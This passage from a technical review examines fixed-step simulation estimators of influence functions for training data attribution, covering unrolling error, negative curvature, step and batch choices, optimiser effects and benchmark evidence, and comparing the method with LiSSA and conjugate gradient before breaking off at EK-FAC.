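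The classical formula does keep a meaning at an unconverged θ*. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove that it describes how the parameters must move for the gradient of the altered loss to stay equal to r. The simulation can estimate this version too. Compute r once, and subtract it from every simulated gradient. The unweighted run then stays at θ*, and the response in the example goes back to 2. (The proximal Bregman objective also keeps it there.)

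Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, then trained it for two more epochs on the same data. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on another rose by 0.066. Drift of this size could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. When they removed single images and retrained for two epochs, the correlation with influence estimates was below 0.15. They suspect that incomplete convergence is part of the cause. But drift shared by every retrained model wouldn't lower the correlation, so this explanation works only if the drift varied between runs.

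### The curse of unrolling

One might expect the response to improve with every step. From an unconverged start, it can get worse first. Scieur and colleagues named this the "curse of unrolling" in 2022 and studied it for quadratic losses. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis to more general losses. In the notation used here, their bound on the error of the derivative after T steps is

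ρ^T × (initial derivative error) + Tρ^{T−1} Γ × (initial distance from the optimum)

Here ρ < 1 is the factor by which each step shrinks distances, and Γ depends on how fast the update's derivatives change from place to place. The first term is the truncation error, and the second grows before it decays. With ρ = 0.95, the factor Tρ^{T−1} rises from 1 after one step to about 7.5 after 20 and is still 0.6 after 100.

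A simple case has exactly this form. Let the training loss be quadratic with h = 0.5, let η = 0.1, and suppose b's gradient is −9 at the starting point and rises steadily to 1 at the minimum. The correct response is 1/h = 2. The simulated response is

2 − 2(0.95)^T − T(0.95)^{T−1}

which starts at 0, falls to −6.3 after 20 steps, and only then climbs towards 2. The early steps pushed the parameters with a gradient of the wrong sign, and it takes many later steps to shrink those pushes away.

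If the simulation starts at the optimum of a quadratic loss, the initial distance is zero, so the second term vanishes. The unweighted run stays at the optimum, leaving only the truncation error, which shrinks from the first step if ηh is below 1 in every direction. If the weight on b is infinitesimal, the same argument holds for any smooth loss, provided the simulation starts at a stationary point.

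Mehmood and colleagues recommend running the algorithm for some extra steps before tracking derivatives. Each extra step multiplies the second term by another factor of ρ. For attribution, the extra steps are plain gradient descent on L, and both weighted runs start from the result. These steps don't involve b, so one run is enough for the whole training set, but the scores then describe the further-trained model. The bound also assumes that every step is a contraction, which is false if the damped curvature is negative in any direction.

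Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, prove a related result for the weights on whole groups of training data, such as code or web text. They assume strongly convex losses, with curvature at least μ in every direction, and split the error in the derivative into two parts:

- The tail error is the truncation error of the Neumann series, and shrinks like (1 − ημ)^T.
- The trajectory error comes from taking gradients along the path instead of at the optimum, and shrinks like ηT(1 − cημ)^T for some constant c. Replacing the exact Hessian with an approximation adds an amount that doesn't shrink with T.

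A simulation that starts at a minimum and uses exact gradients has only the tail error.

An example from the same paper shows how an unconverged start can reverse a score. Two groups of data have losses θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2, with equal weights, and the validation loss is θ²/2. Shifting weight to the first group should reduce the validation loss, because it moves the training minimum from 0.5 towards 0. Training starts at θ = −10 with η = 0.1. For the first 28 steps, the derivative indicates that this shift raises the validation loss, because the second group pulls the parameter towards zero slightly faster. The sign becomes correct at step 29, when the parameter passes zero. In this case the parameter's response has the right sign throughout, and the error comes from taking the query gradient at a parameter value that has not converged.

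### Negative curvature

If λ is too small to offset a negative curvature, the simulated response grows without bound as the number of steps increases. For example, with h = −0.05 and η = 0.03, each step multiplies the existing displacement by 1.0015.

| Steps T | Response at h = −0.05 | Response at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 381 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 35,900 | 150 |

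The inverse Hessian gives −20, which the simulation never approaches. After 200 steps, the response is still close to that of a flat direction, and growth dominates only after around 1/(η|h|), or 667 steps. Stopping early therefore gives some protection against mild negative curvature. But the problem doesn't show up in a short run, and running more steps, the usual fix for truncation error, makes it worse. At this step size, a direction with h = 0.01 needs 15,349 steps to reach a 1% error, by which time the response at h = −0.05 would be about 200 billion.

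The linear theory fails quickly when curvature is strongly negative. Schioppa and colleagues report a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 for a ResNet, which regularisation of the order of 10⁻⁴ barely offsets. At η = 0.03, each simulated step would multiply the displacement in that direction by 1.15. The linear theory predicts a response of about 3 after 20 steps and 3 × 10¹¹ after 200. Long before step 200, a real run would move too far from θ* for the Hessian there to describe its behaviour.

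To make that direction stable, λ has to exceed 5, which also makes all the directions with curvature well below 5 respond nearly alike. Simulating with the Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids the negative curvature at the start but changes the target. A third option, which Schioppa and colleagues suggest for influence functions, is to keep only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which removes the nearly flat directions. A simulation would also have to remove the directions with large negative curvature, which destabilize it most.

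### How large should ε be?

A large ε lets higher-order effects into the score, while a tiny one leaves a difference between two outputs that the computer can't represent accurately. With x = ε/N, the two-run score has a higher-order error of about Cx² for some constant C. Suppose each output also carries a rounding error of up to δ. The difference between two outputs is then off by up to 2δ, and dividing by 2x turns this into δ/x. The total error is at most

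Cx² + δ/x

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2Cx = δ/x², so the best choice is

x = (δ/(2C))^{1/3}

At that point the rounding error is twice the higher-order error, and the total is 3Cx².

In the model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 6, the converged two-run score for the 6 is 3/(1 − x²), so C = 3. The model's output is also 3. Single-precision arithmetic rounds with a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the best x is 0.0031, which gives an error of about 0.0001 in a score of 3. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training, the best x is 0.125 and the error is 0.14, or 5%. The mirrored variant's higher-order error is proportional to x, so its best x is √(δ/C). In single precision, its error is then 0.0015, about 17 times the two-run score's error.

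C can be much larger in flat directions. Let b's own loss have curvature σ_b in a direction with damped curvature h. The up-weighted run has curvature h + xσ_b there and the down-weighted run h − xσ_b, so the converged two-run response is too large by a factor of

1/(1 − (xσ_b/h)²)

For σ_b = 1 and h = 0.01, an x of 0.0031 makes the response 11% too large. Above x = 0.01, the down-weighted run has negative curvature and diverges.

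Rounding becomes the main risk for large training sets, because x is ε divided by N. With a million examples, ε = 0.1, an output of 2.5 and a true score of 1, the two outputs should differ by 2 × 10⁻⁷. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near 2.5 are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so at best the computed score is 0 or 1.2. Raising ε to 100 makes the difference a thousand times larger and keeps x at only 0.0001. It is fine for ε to exceed 1 because only ε/N has to be small.

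Rounding can also erase the displacement if a step changes a parameter by less than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Storing the displacement separately from θ* prevents this during the run. At the readout, one can avoid the subtraction by computing g_q and taking its dot product with the displacement, which requires a backward pass. One can check ε by halving it and recomputing a few scores, which reduces a higher-order error by a factor of about four and roughly doubles a rounding error.

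### Minibatches

Calculating the gradient over the whole training set at each step takes a lot of compute, so a practical simulation would use a random batch. The batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise, and this noise moves the parameters even if they start at an exact minimum.

If both runs use the same batches in the same order, the batch noise pushes them the same way and cancels to first order. With different batches, the noise does not cancel, and dividing by 2ε/N magnifies it. In the one-parameter model with h = 0.5, g_b = 1 and η = 0.1, the response after 20 steps is 1.28. If the batch noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the two end points has a standard deviation of 0.0042. With ε/N = 0.001, the estimated response then has a standard deviation of 2.1, which is larger than the response. Making ε ten times smaller raises that standard deviation to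 21.

Schioppa and colleagues recommend sharing batches for the same reason. They also fix the random numbers used for dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Using the same batch sequence for every training example exposes them all to the same Hessians, but some noise remains. Each step multiplies the displacement by I minus η times the Hessian of that step's batch. For a quadratic loss and a constant g_b, the average over random batch sequences is exactly S_T g_b, but the results of single sequences scatter around it. Das and colleagues find that random gradients also add a noise term of order √η to their bound, and longer runs shrink it only if the step size falls as well.

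The simulation has to apply the extra weight on b at every step, whether or not b is in the batch, because a 200-step run with batches of 64 from a million examples has only about a 1% chance of drawing b.

### Adaptive optimisers

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. AdamW, the version most language models use, applies weight decay separately. To see what rescaling alone does, leave out momentum, hold the scaling fixed, and put it in a diagonal matrix P. After T steps the response is

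[I − (I − ηPH_λ)^T] H_λ⁻¹ g_b

If the steps are stable, preconditioning with P leads to the same inverse-Hessian response in the limit, but the response before convergence is different. At T = 1, it is ηPg_b instead of ηg_b. Suppose two parameters don't interact, both have curvature h = 0.1 and a full response of 10, and P multiplies the second parameter's steps by 10. After 200 steps at η = 0.03, the first parameter's response is 4.5 and the second's is 9.98. Plain gradient descent would give 4.5 for both. The choice of optimiser therefore hardly matters if we want to know how the minimum moves and can run to convergence, but at finite T it changes which examples rank highest.

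Restarting Adam with empty averages causes a worse problem. At a stationary point, the full-batch gradient of the altered loss is just ±(ε/N)g_b. Adam divides this gradient by its own magnitude, so each parameter moves by about η on the first step, however small ε is (unless the gradient is so tiny that the small constant in Adam's denominator dominates). Dividing by 2ε/N then gives a score that grows tenfold when ε is made ten times smaller. The simulation needs to start with the averages saved from the original training, so that the extra weight on b changes the scaling only slightly.

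Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much the wrong optimiser matters. They divide the errors of methods that follow an example's effect through training into three kinds:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one, such as the wrong optimiser or batch order.
- Algorithm-level errors come from the approximations in the method, mainly keeping only first-order effects.
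- System-level errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give identical results each time. These were comparatively small in their experiments.

AdamW-influence changes the batch gradient at one step where the example appeared, then follows the derivatives of the parameters and of both running averages through the remaining AdamW steps. The change has to enter through the gradient because the running average of squared gradients depends nonlinearly on the gradient. With plain SGD, shifting the parameters directly would be equivalent.

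The table compares the simulation with SGD-influence, which assumes plain gradient steps, on models trained with AdamW. It gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and true effects. The true effect of an example is the change in loss when the example is removed from a single batch and the rest of the run is replayed unchanged.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
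|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When Deng and colleagues trained the networks with SGD instead, the ranking of the two formulas reversed. For the small network at 10⁻³, SGD-influence scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, and neither formula is better in itself.

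The best figures in the table should be read with care because they come from networks that hardly trained. The MNIST networks trained for one epoch, which is 78 steps. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the correlation is 0.95, no parameter moves much more than 0.0001. At 10⁻³, where the network can learn something, even the matched formula reaches a correlation of only 0.21.

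The GPT-2 results show the effect of training length more clearly. With text blocks of 256 tokens and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the data (and so the number of steps, from 48 to 96) cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At 10⁻⁵, doubling the data lowered it only from 0.81 to 0.79.

Once the optimiser was corrected, almost all the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of the parameter change. Deng and colleagues derive a proxy for this error that needs no retraining. At each step, it adds terms proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the predicted displacement. Across 4,992 training examples in each of four settings, its Spearman correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A similar calculation could flag the examples whose simulated scores are least reliable, but it would need an extra Hessian-vector product per step.

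### How long do linear predictions last?

Basu and colleagues gave one of the first broad reports that influence estimates fail in deep networks. On the Iris flower data, they used a network small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay but 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, and it fell with depth, while the largest curvature rose. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic approximation made only a small difference, so the solver wasn't the main problem. The actual parameter changes no longer matched the first-order prediction. They retrained from θ*, where the simulation also starts, but removed the example completely.

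Schioppa and colleagues looked at how this mismatch develops over time. They prove that the distance between a run with added weight ε and one without it is at most proportional to

ε · A_T · (1 + e^{cA_T})

where A_T is the sum of the learning rates up to step T and c depends on how sharply the gradient changes. This is only an upper bound, so they checked it by giving 16 training examples extra weight and continuing to train BERT, a language model, and a ResNet. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

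In the slower phase, the fitted growth rate depended on ε, which is direct evidence of nonlinearity. If the displacement were proportional to ε, doubling ε would double the distance at every step and leave the growth rate the same.

They then tested influence scores computed at a fixed checkpoint. From that checkpoint, they lowered the weight of one training example at a time by 1/100 and continued training with the same batches. At each step, they correlated the scores with the actual loss changes on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of reweighting an example over only a limited amount of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

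This result is less damaging for the simulation than for the scores it tested. Those scores used either the gradients or the inverse Hessian at the checkpoint, so they did not depend on the number of steps. A T-step simulation follows the path that the test measured, and with the same batches, optimiser and weight change it would reproduce the result by construction. However, scaling the simulated response up or down becomes harder to justify. If the response is no longer proportional to ε, dividing it by ε/N gives a number that holds only for that ε.

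Adjusting for the optimiser also gave a different result in this test from the one Deng and colleagues found. BERT was trained with Adam, and when Schioppa and colleagues rescaled the gradients to account for this, their gradient-based scores predicted worse. This may be because they used only the scaling at one checkpoint, whereas Deng and colleagues followed the optimiser's running averages through every step.

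A longer look-ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more first-order error, though small steps slow that accumulation. Deng and colleagues tested this trade-off by using influence scores to choose data during training. At each step, they scored 64 candidate examples by their predicted effect on the validation loss K steps later, and trained on the best 32. On the small MNIST network, they tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The test error was lowest with K = 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², K = 10 at 10⁻³ and K = 25 at 10⁻⁴.

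The best look-ahead grew much more slowly than the learning rate shrank, so keeping ηK constant would be a poor rule. The best value at 10⁻⁴ was 25, but that was also the longest look-ahead tested, so the true best could be higher. These values don't transfer directly to T because they come from a network that was still learning. A simulation that starts near a minimum should stay linear for longer.

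## How well has the method predicted the results of retraining?

The only published test of the fixed-step estimator against retrained models is in Ma and Nyarko's own paper, and it covers one small network. In that test, the estimator did about as well as the best established methods. The test gives much less information about whether the simulation came close to the damped influence score, as it should according to the derivation.

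### The benchmark and the sweep

The network, a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) with 0.11 million parameters, classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. The task comes from *dattri*, the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, which supplies 5,000 training images and 500 test images as queries. Ma and Nyarko report both the LOO score and the LDS, but they don't say how many models they retrained to compute the LDS. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, use 50 for experiments on the same benchmark's datasets and models.

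The main competitor is TRAK, which compresses each gradient with a random projection, often to a few thousand numbers. It then replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the compressed training gradients. TRAK was generally the strongest method in the original benchmark.

Ma and Nyarko first varied the unroll depth T and the step size η. Both scores rose sharply until about T = 200 and then levelled off. A step size of 0.03 gave the steadiest improvement. With smaller step sizes, the scores took longer to reach the same level, while with the largest they rose fastest at first and then declined slightly at large T.

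The LDS levelling off at T = 200 is weak evidence that S_T has converged to H_λ⁻¹ (see the section on truncation). With λ = 0.01, the response in a direction of zero curvature nearly doubles between steps 200 and 400. If the LDS stays the same over those steps, either the flat directions hardly affect the ranking of subsets in this network, or the noise between retrained models hides their effect.

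A third possibility is that the plateau marks a good amount of damping for this task. Stopping after T steps acts like extra damping of about 1/(ηT), so raising T amounts to lowering λ. Wang and colleagues observed that the LDS often has a single peak as λ varies. As T grows, the LDS should therefore rise, flatten near the peak and eventually fall, even in a model where the linear theory is exact. A longer simulation would then approach the damped influence score but predict retraining less well.

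### Why did the largest step size decline?

Ma and Nyarko give two explanations for the decline. When they discuss T, they suggest that a long simulation leaves the region where the linear approximation holds. When they discuss η, they attribute the decline to instability, meaning that ηh exceeds 2 in some direction.

Instability is a poor explanation for a slight decline. If ηh were 2.05 in just one direction, each step would multiply the displacement in that direction by −1.05. In the linear theory, 200 such steps would make the displacement about 17,000 times larger, and it would dominate the scores of any example with a noticeable gradient in that direction. Mild negative curvature or damping that has become too weak could cause a gentler decline.

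One could tell these causes apart by changing one setting at a time:

- A smaller ε shrinks the displacements, so it should help if they have outgrown the linear region. (It wouldn't help if training had stopped early, because both runs would then drift whatever ε was.)
- A smaller η with proportionally more steps should cure instability. It would leave the other causes almost unchanged, since they depend mainly on the product ηT.
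- A larger λ should help if the cause is negative curvature or too little damping.

Plotting the existing results against ηT instead of T would be a useful start, since it needs no new simulations. If the curves for different step sizes then coincide, the step size itself isn't the problem.

### The headline scores

Ma and Nyarko report a LOO score of 0.022 and an LDS of 0.49. In the text, they give figures only for their own method, and they show the baselines, taken from the benchmark, in a bar chart. They describe their scores inconsistently, first as "comparable to the best-performing baselines" and in the next passage as the highest of all. They take the result to show "stronger alignment with the true influence-function targets", but LOO and LDS compare scores with retrained models, not with the influence function. A method could predict retraining better by moving away from the influence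 score, as SOURCE does when it accounts for unfinished training.

A LOO score of 0.022 is close to zero. The scores account for about 0.05% (0.022 squared) of the variation in the actual changes. For a single query, two unrelated lists of 5,000 numbers would have a correlation of around 0.014 in either direction by chance. Averaging over 500 queries makes the figure more reliable, but less so than if each query used separately retrained models. Without error bars, readers can't judge whether 0.022 is better than another method's 0.015. Deng and colleagues concluded that LOO is a poor measure for nonlinear models.

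The LOO and LDS results are both close to what a moderately good method would get on a very noisy test. Suppose the noise between training runs is 29.5 times as large as the typical effect of one image, and the method's scores would have a correlation of 0.65 with the effects without noise. The LOO score would then be 0.65/29.5, or 0.022. A random half of the data has about 35 times the effect of one image, so the LDS would be around 0.65 × 35/√(35² + 29.5²) = 0.50. Even perfect predictions would score only 0.034 on LOO and about 0.77 on LDS.

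Those numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the effects of single images add up and that the noise is equally large in both tests, and other combinations would fit too. By these numbers, a useful LOO test would need about 870 runs for each removed image, or 87,000 for 100 images, to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. That may be feasible for a network this small, and a method with the assumed accuracy would then score about 0.46.

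The LDS of 0.49 is the more meaningful result because it shows that the scores, summed over a subset, help predict how a model trained on that subset will behave. But if the benchmark used 50 subsets, a correlation of this size for one query would have a standard error of about 0.11. Averaging over queries reduces this error, but by less than if each query had its own retrained models. Small gaps between methods are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of their spread.

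### Was the comparison fair?

Ma and Nyarko swept T and η on the same network and with the same two scores as in the final comparison. They don't mention setting aside queries or retrained models for choosing the settings. The baseline results came from the benchmark, and according to Wang and colleagues, such benchmarks mostly keep the settings from each method's original paper.

Tuning could change a method's score substantially. Wang and colleagues tuned several attribution methods on digits with a multilayer perceptron, on images with a larger network, and on text with GPT-2. In one case, raising the damping term λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence function computed by conjugate gradient. TRAK was also sensitive to damping. It did poorly at low damping when gradients were compressed to 8,192 numbers, but with well-chosen damping, larger projections scored better than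 smaller ones.

The best checkpoint also varied between networks. On the digits network, scores computed after five epochs had the highest LDS, but the same choice worked poorly for the larger image network. Training for longer before computing scores could make them worse, and Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question.

The simulation at η = 0.03 and T = 200 has an implied damping of about 0.17, far above either of the values in that conjugate-gradient comparison. Some of its success may therefore come from better-chosen damping, which the baselines could also have used. In a fair test, every method would get the same tuning effort, and the baselines would include an influence function with λ near 0.17. The settings could also be chosen without retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a way to do this for λ, and one could try adapting it to choose ηT.

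### What the paper leaves out

The paper introduces an analysis of T, η and λ, but its discussion of λ contains no experimental results. It also doesn't give the λ or ε used for the headline scores, or the batch size, if the simulation used batches. It has no error bars or link to code, and it doesn't specify whether the scores come from the two-run method or the mirrored variant.

Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the simulation included damping or relied only on stopping early, or how much leftover gradients and batch noise affected the scores.

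The text describes the comparison as covering "larger architectures", but all the results are for the 0.11-million-parameter network. The benchmark also has tasks with larger models, including an image network with 4.8 million parameters, a music model with 13.3 million and GPT-2 with 124 million, and it provides the material for computing an LDS for each. These would be more demanding tests, since only TRAK got useful results on the complex models in the original benchmark.

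The scores also don't test the size of the predicted effects, because both measures ignore scale. Ma and Nyarko want to use attribution to pay publishers, and a payment formula might depend on how large a contribution was as well as where it ranks. One could check the predicted sizes with the existing retrained models by fitting a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones. With the correct sign and factor of N, the slope should be 1. If truncation makes the predicted effects too small, the slope will be above 1.

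### Separating truncation from the mismatch with retraining

A simulated score can disagree with retraining for at least three reasons. The simulation may have departed from the linear theory, it may have stopped too early, or the damped influence score may itself predict retraining poorly. A network with 110,000 parameters is small enough for researchers to measure each of these separately.

A server with a few hundred gigabytes of memory could hold its Hessian and compute all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. With those and the gradients of the 5,000 training images and 500 queries, one can calculate both −g_q⊤ S_T g_b and −g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b for any T, η and λ, without running any more simulations. The eigenvalues also show how large λ must be to remove the negative curvature. Three comparisons then locate the error:

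| First quantity | Second quantity | What their difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated score | −g_q⊤ S_T g_b | Nonlinearity, rounding and batch noise |
| −g_q⊤ S_T g_b | −g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b | Truncation error |
| −g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b | Change after retraining | Mismatch with retraining, plus noise between runs |

The first two comparisons don't require retrained models, so the noise that makes the LOO test unreliable doesn't affect them. They can use the size of each error as well as a rank correlation.

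Computing the LDS for all three scores would show whether truncation matters in practice. If the exact score at the chosen λ has a higher LDS than the simulation, stopping early reduces accuracy, and if it has a lower one, the extra damping from stopping early helps. An exact score with damping λ + 1/(ηT) would test the second explanation, because it should do about as well as the simulation if that explanation is right.

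Logistic regression on the same digits would be an even easier place to start. That model has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian takes up only about 250 megabytes, and its loss has no negative curvature. The attribution methods in the benchmark also beat chance on leave-one-out (LOO) tests of that model, so comparing predictions with the results of single removals would be informative.

Hong and colleagues' comparison of Hessian approximations already provides much of what this experiment needs. They varied the length of training and the depth and width of the networks, because each affects how accurate the approximations are. S_T would fit into the same design as another approximation to the inverse. They also note that there has been little research on solver error.

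### Later work

Ma and Nyarko posted their eight-page paper, labelled a work in progress, on 25 November 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no later version, independent replication or test on a larger model, although an unpublished or little-noticed one could exist.

In *dattri-LLM*, the group behind the benchmark (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs gradient-based attribution on models with up to 110 billion parameters, a million times the size of the network in the 2025 test. The paper's survey of attribution methods doesn't include the fixed-step estimator. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports better results than earlier methods on language models, but its query-side results don't apply to Ma and Nyarko's estimator.

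## How does it compare with methods that solve for the inverse Hessian?

Implicit differentiation requires solving H_λ u = g for u, where g is the gradient of either the training example or the query. LiSSA and conjugate gradient do this iteratively, while EK-FAC inverts a simpler matrix. Like the simulation, all three methods estimate the damped influence score, or the same score with the Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of H, so we can compare their errors directly.

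Solving the system H_λu = g is the same as minimising the quadratic ½u⊤H_λu − u⊤g, whose gradient is H_λu − g. The two iterative methods descend this quadratic.

### LiSSA

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm) runs stochastic gradient descent on that quadratic. At each step it draws a random batch and uses the batch's Hessian H̃_t in place of H:

u_{t+1} = u_t − η[(H̃_t + λI)u_t − g]

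LiSSA starts from u_0 = 0. The first step gives u_1 = ηg, and the second gives u_2 = η[I + (I − η(H̃_1 + λI))]g. The average of H̃_1 over batches is H, so the mean of u_2 is η[I + (I − ηH_λ)]g, which is S_2 g. Because the batches are independent, every later step multiplies the mean by I − ηH_λ and adds ηg. The mean of u_T is therefore S_T g, so LiSSA has the same truncation error as the simulation.

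Published versions differ in two details that affect the result. Some start from u_0 = g, which adds a term (I − ηH_λ)^T g that shrinks as T grows. Others add g instead of ηg at each step, so they converge to H_λ⁻¹g/η, which must then be multiplied by η.

Most users apply LiSSA to the query gradient. The usual reason, given by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, is that people typically have a few queries and many training examples. With full batches and the same T, η and λ, applying LiSSA to the query gradient gives the same score to first order as Ma and Nyarko's simulation from the training example, because S_T is symmetric.

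### Choosing LiSSA's settings from the spectrum

LiSSA has a reputation for being unreliable and hard to tune. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) attribute much of this to the batch size and show that the average result can converge while individual runs diverge.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and one training example in 100 has curvature 100 while the rest have none, so the mean curvature is 1. With η = 0.1 and a batch of one, a step usually leaves the error unchanged, but one time in 100 it multiplies the error by −9. The average multiplier is 0.9, so the average error shrinks. But the average squared multiplier is 0.99 + 0.01 × 81 = 1.8, so the average squared error grows exponentially. A batch of ten lowers the average squared multiplier to 0.91, and the average squared error then shrinks too.

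For the Gauss-Newton Hessian, Klochkov and Liu derive three rules, in which σ_max is the largest eigenvalue and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues:

- The step size η should be 1/(σ_max + λ).
- The batch size should be at least C × trace/σ_max, where C is a constant moderately above 1.
- The number of steps should be proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The batch rule relies on an empirically checked assumption about how much batch Hessians vary. Both the trace and σ_max can be estimated from products with random vectors. The table gives the paper's recommendations for λ = 5 and C = 2. The last column applies the same formula, 2/(ηλ), to a smaller λ.

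| Model | σ_max | η | Smallest batch | Steps, λ = 5 | Steps, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 | 67,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 | 100,000 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 | 200,000 |
| Llama-1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

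The batch requirement is easy to meet for language models, since one text sequence usually has more than 200 tokens. (The entry of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a misprint, since the paper's rule and published trace give about 87.) The number of steps is manageable only because λ is so large. Even then, the recommended depths leave out 8% to 14% of the response in a direction of zero curvature.

Batch size also affected convergence in practice. Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10, averaging ten runs for the smallest batch to equalise the amount of data. The scores still converged more slowly with batches of 10.

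These rules are also useful for the simulation. If its two runs use the same batches, the difference between them follows LiSSA's recursion to first order, with the same random Hessians. The match is closest for the proximal Bregman objective, where every batch has zero gradient at θ*, so batch noise doesn't move the unweighted run.

Klochkov and Liu's main experiment comes close to a direct comparison of fixed-step simulation with LiSSA. They estimated the proximal Bregman response by fine-tuning ResNets from θ* with a tiny extra weight on one image, which is a one-run version of the simulation. They used the same step size, batch size and number of steps as LiSSA, and compared the two estimates for 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images the estimates agreed closely, for some both were near zero, and for others both were large but disagreed.

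They suggest that in the last group, fine-tuning moved the model too far for the quadratic approximation. That is hard to reconcile with their settings, because with an added weight of 10⁻⁸ and λ = 5, the displacement under the linear theory is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the length of the image's gradient. If they really used batches of 5 for ResNet-50, divergence is another possible explanation. The agreement in the first group supports the linear theory, but it can't reveal truncation error, because both methods stopped at the same step.

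### Conjugate gradient

LiSSA and the simulation use the same step size in every direction. Conjugate gradient, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952, chooses each step from what it has already learned about the matrix. It starts with u = 0 and sets both the residual r and the search direction p to g. Each step then does the following:

1. Compute a = (r⊤r)/(p⊤H_λp) and add ap to u.
2. Subtract aH_λp from r to get the new residual r′.
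3. Set the new direction to r′ + (r′⊤r′/r⊤r)p.

This takes one Hessian-vector product per step. The directions are chosen so that a new step never undoes the progress of an earlier one.

The truncation example has four damped curvatures, 10.01, 1.01, 0.11 and 0.01. If both gradients have component 1 along each of the corresponding directions, the damped influence score is −110.2. Conjugate gradient gives −1.4, −9.0, −37.6 and −110.2 after one, two, three and four steps. The simulation gives −11.3 after 200 steps at η = 0.03.

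This example flatters conjugate gradient, which finishes in as many steps as there are distinct curvatures. A real network has a nearly continuous range of them, and there the standard guarantee is that the error shrinks at least as fast as

2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^T

The number of steps therefore grows with √κ, whereas fixed-step descent needs a number proportional to κ. When curvatures range from 0.01 to 10.01, κ is 1,001.

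| Method | Steps for a 1% error |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps, η = 0.03 | 15,349 |
| Fixed steps, best η | 2,305 |
| Fixed steps with best η and momentum | about 165 |
| Conjugate gradient | at most 84 |

In every row, the error in a score is at most 1% of the geometric mean of b's influence on itself and q's influence on itself. For the ResNet-50 spectrum with λ = 0.01, conjugate gradient would need about 500 steps, compared with 82,000 for fixed steps.

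The simulation can easily benefit from momentum (the third row), because adding it to both runs takes one line of code. The best settings are β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))² and η = 4/(√h_max + √h_min)², which are 0.88 and 0.375 here. But this step size is just below the stability limit, so a slightly low estimate of h_max would make the runs diverge. Runs much shorter than 165 steps also overshoot badly in steep directions. Momentum with a smaller η is safer and still far better than no momentum.

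Conjugate gradient handles the noise from random batches poorly because its step sizes and directions assume that the matrix stays the same. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives this problem as the reason people usually prefer LiSSA for attribution. Without random batches, each of the 84 steps needs a pass through the whole training set or a fixed subset of it.

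Conjugate gradient also requires every damped curvature to be positive. If p⊤H_λp is negative at any step, the user knows immediately that λ is too small, but a short simulation would not reveal this.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) doesn't iterate at all. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian and simplifies it until direct inversion is feasible.

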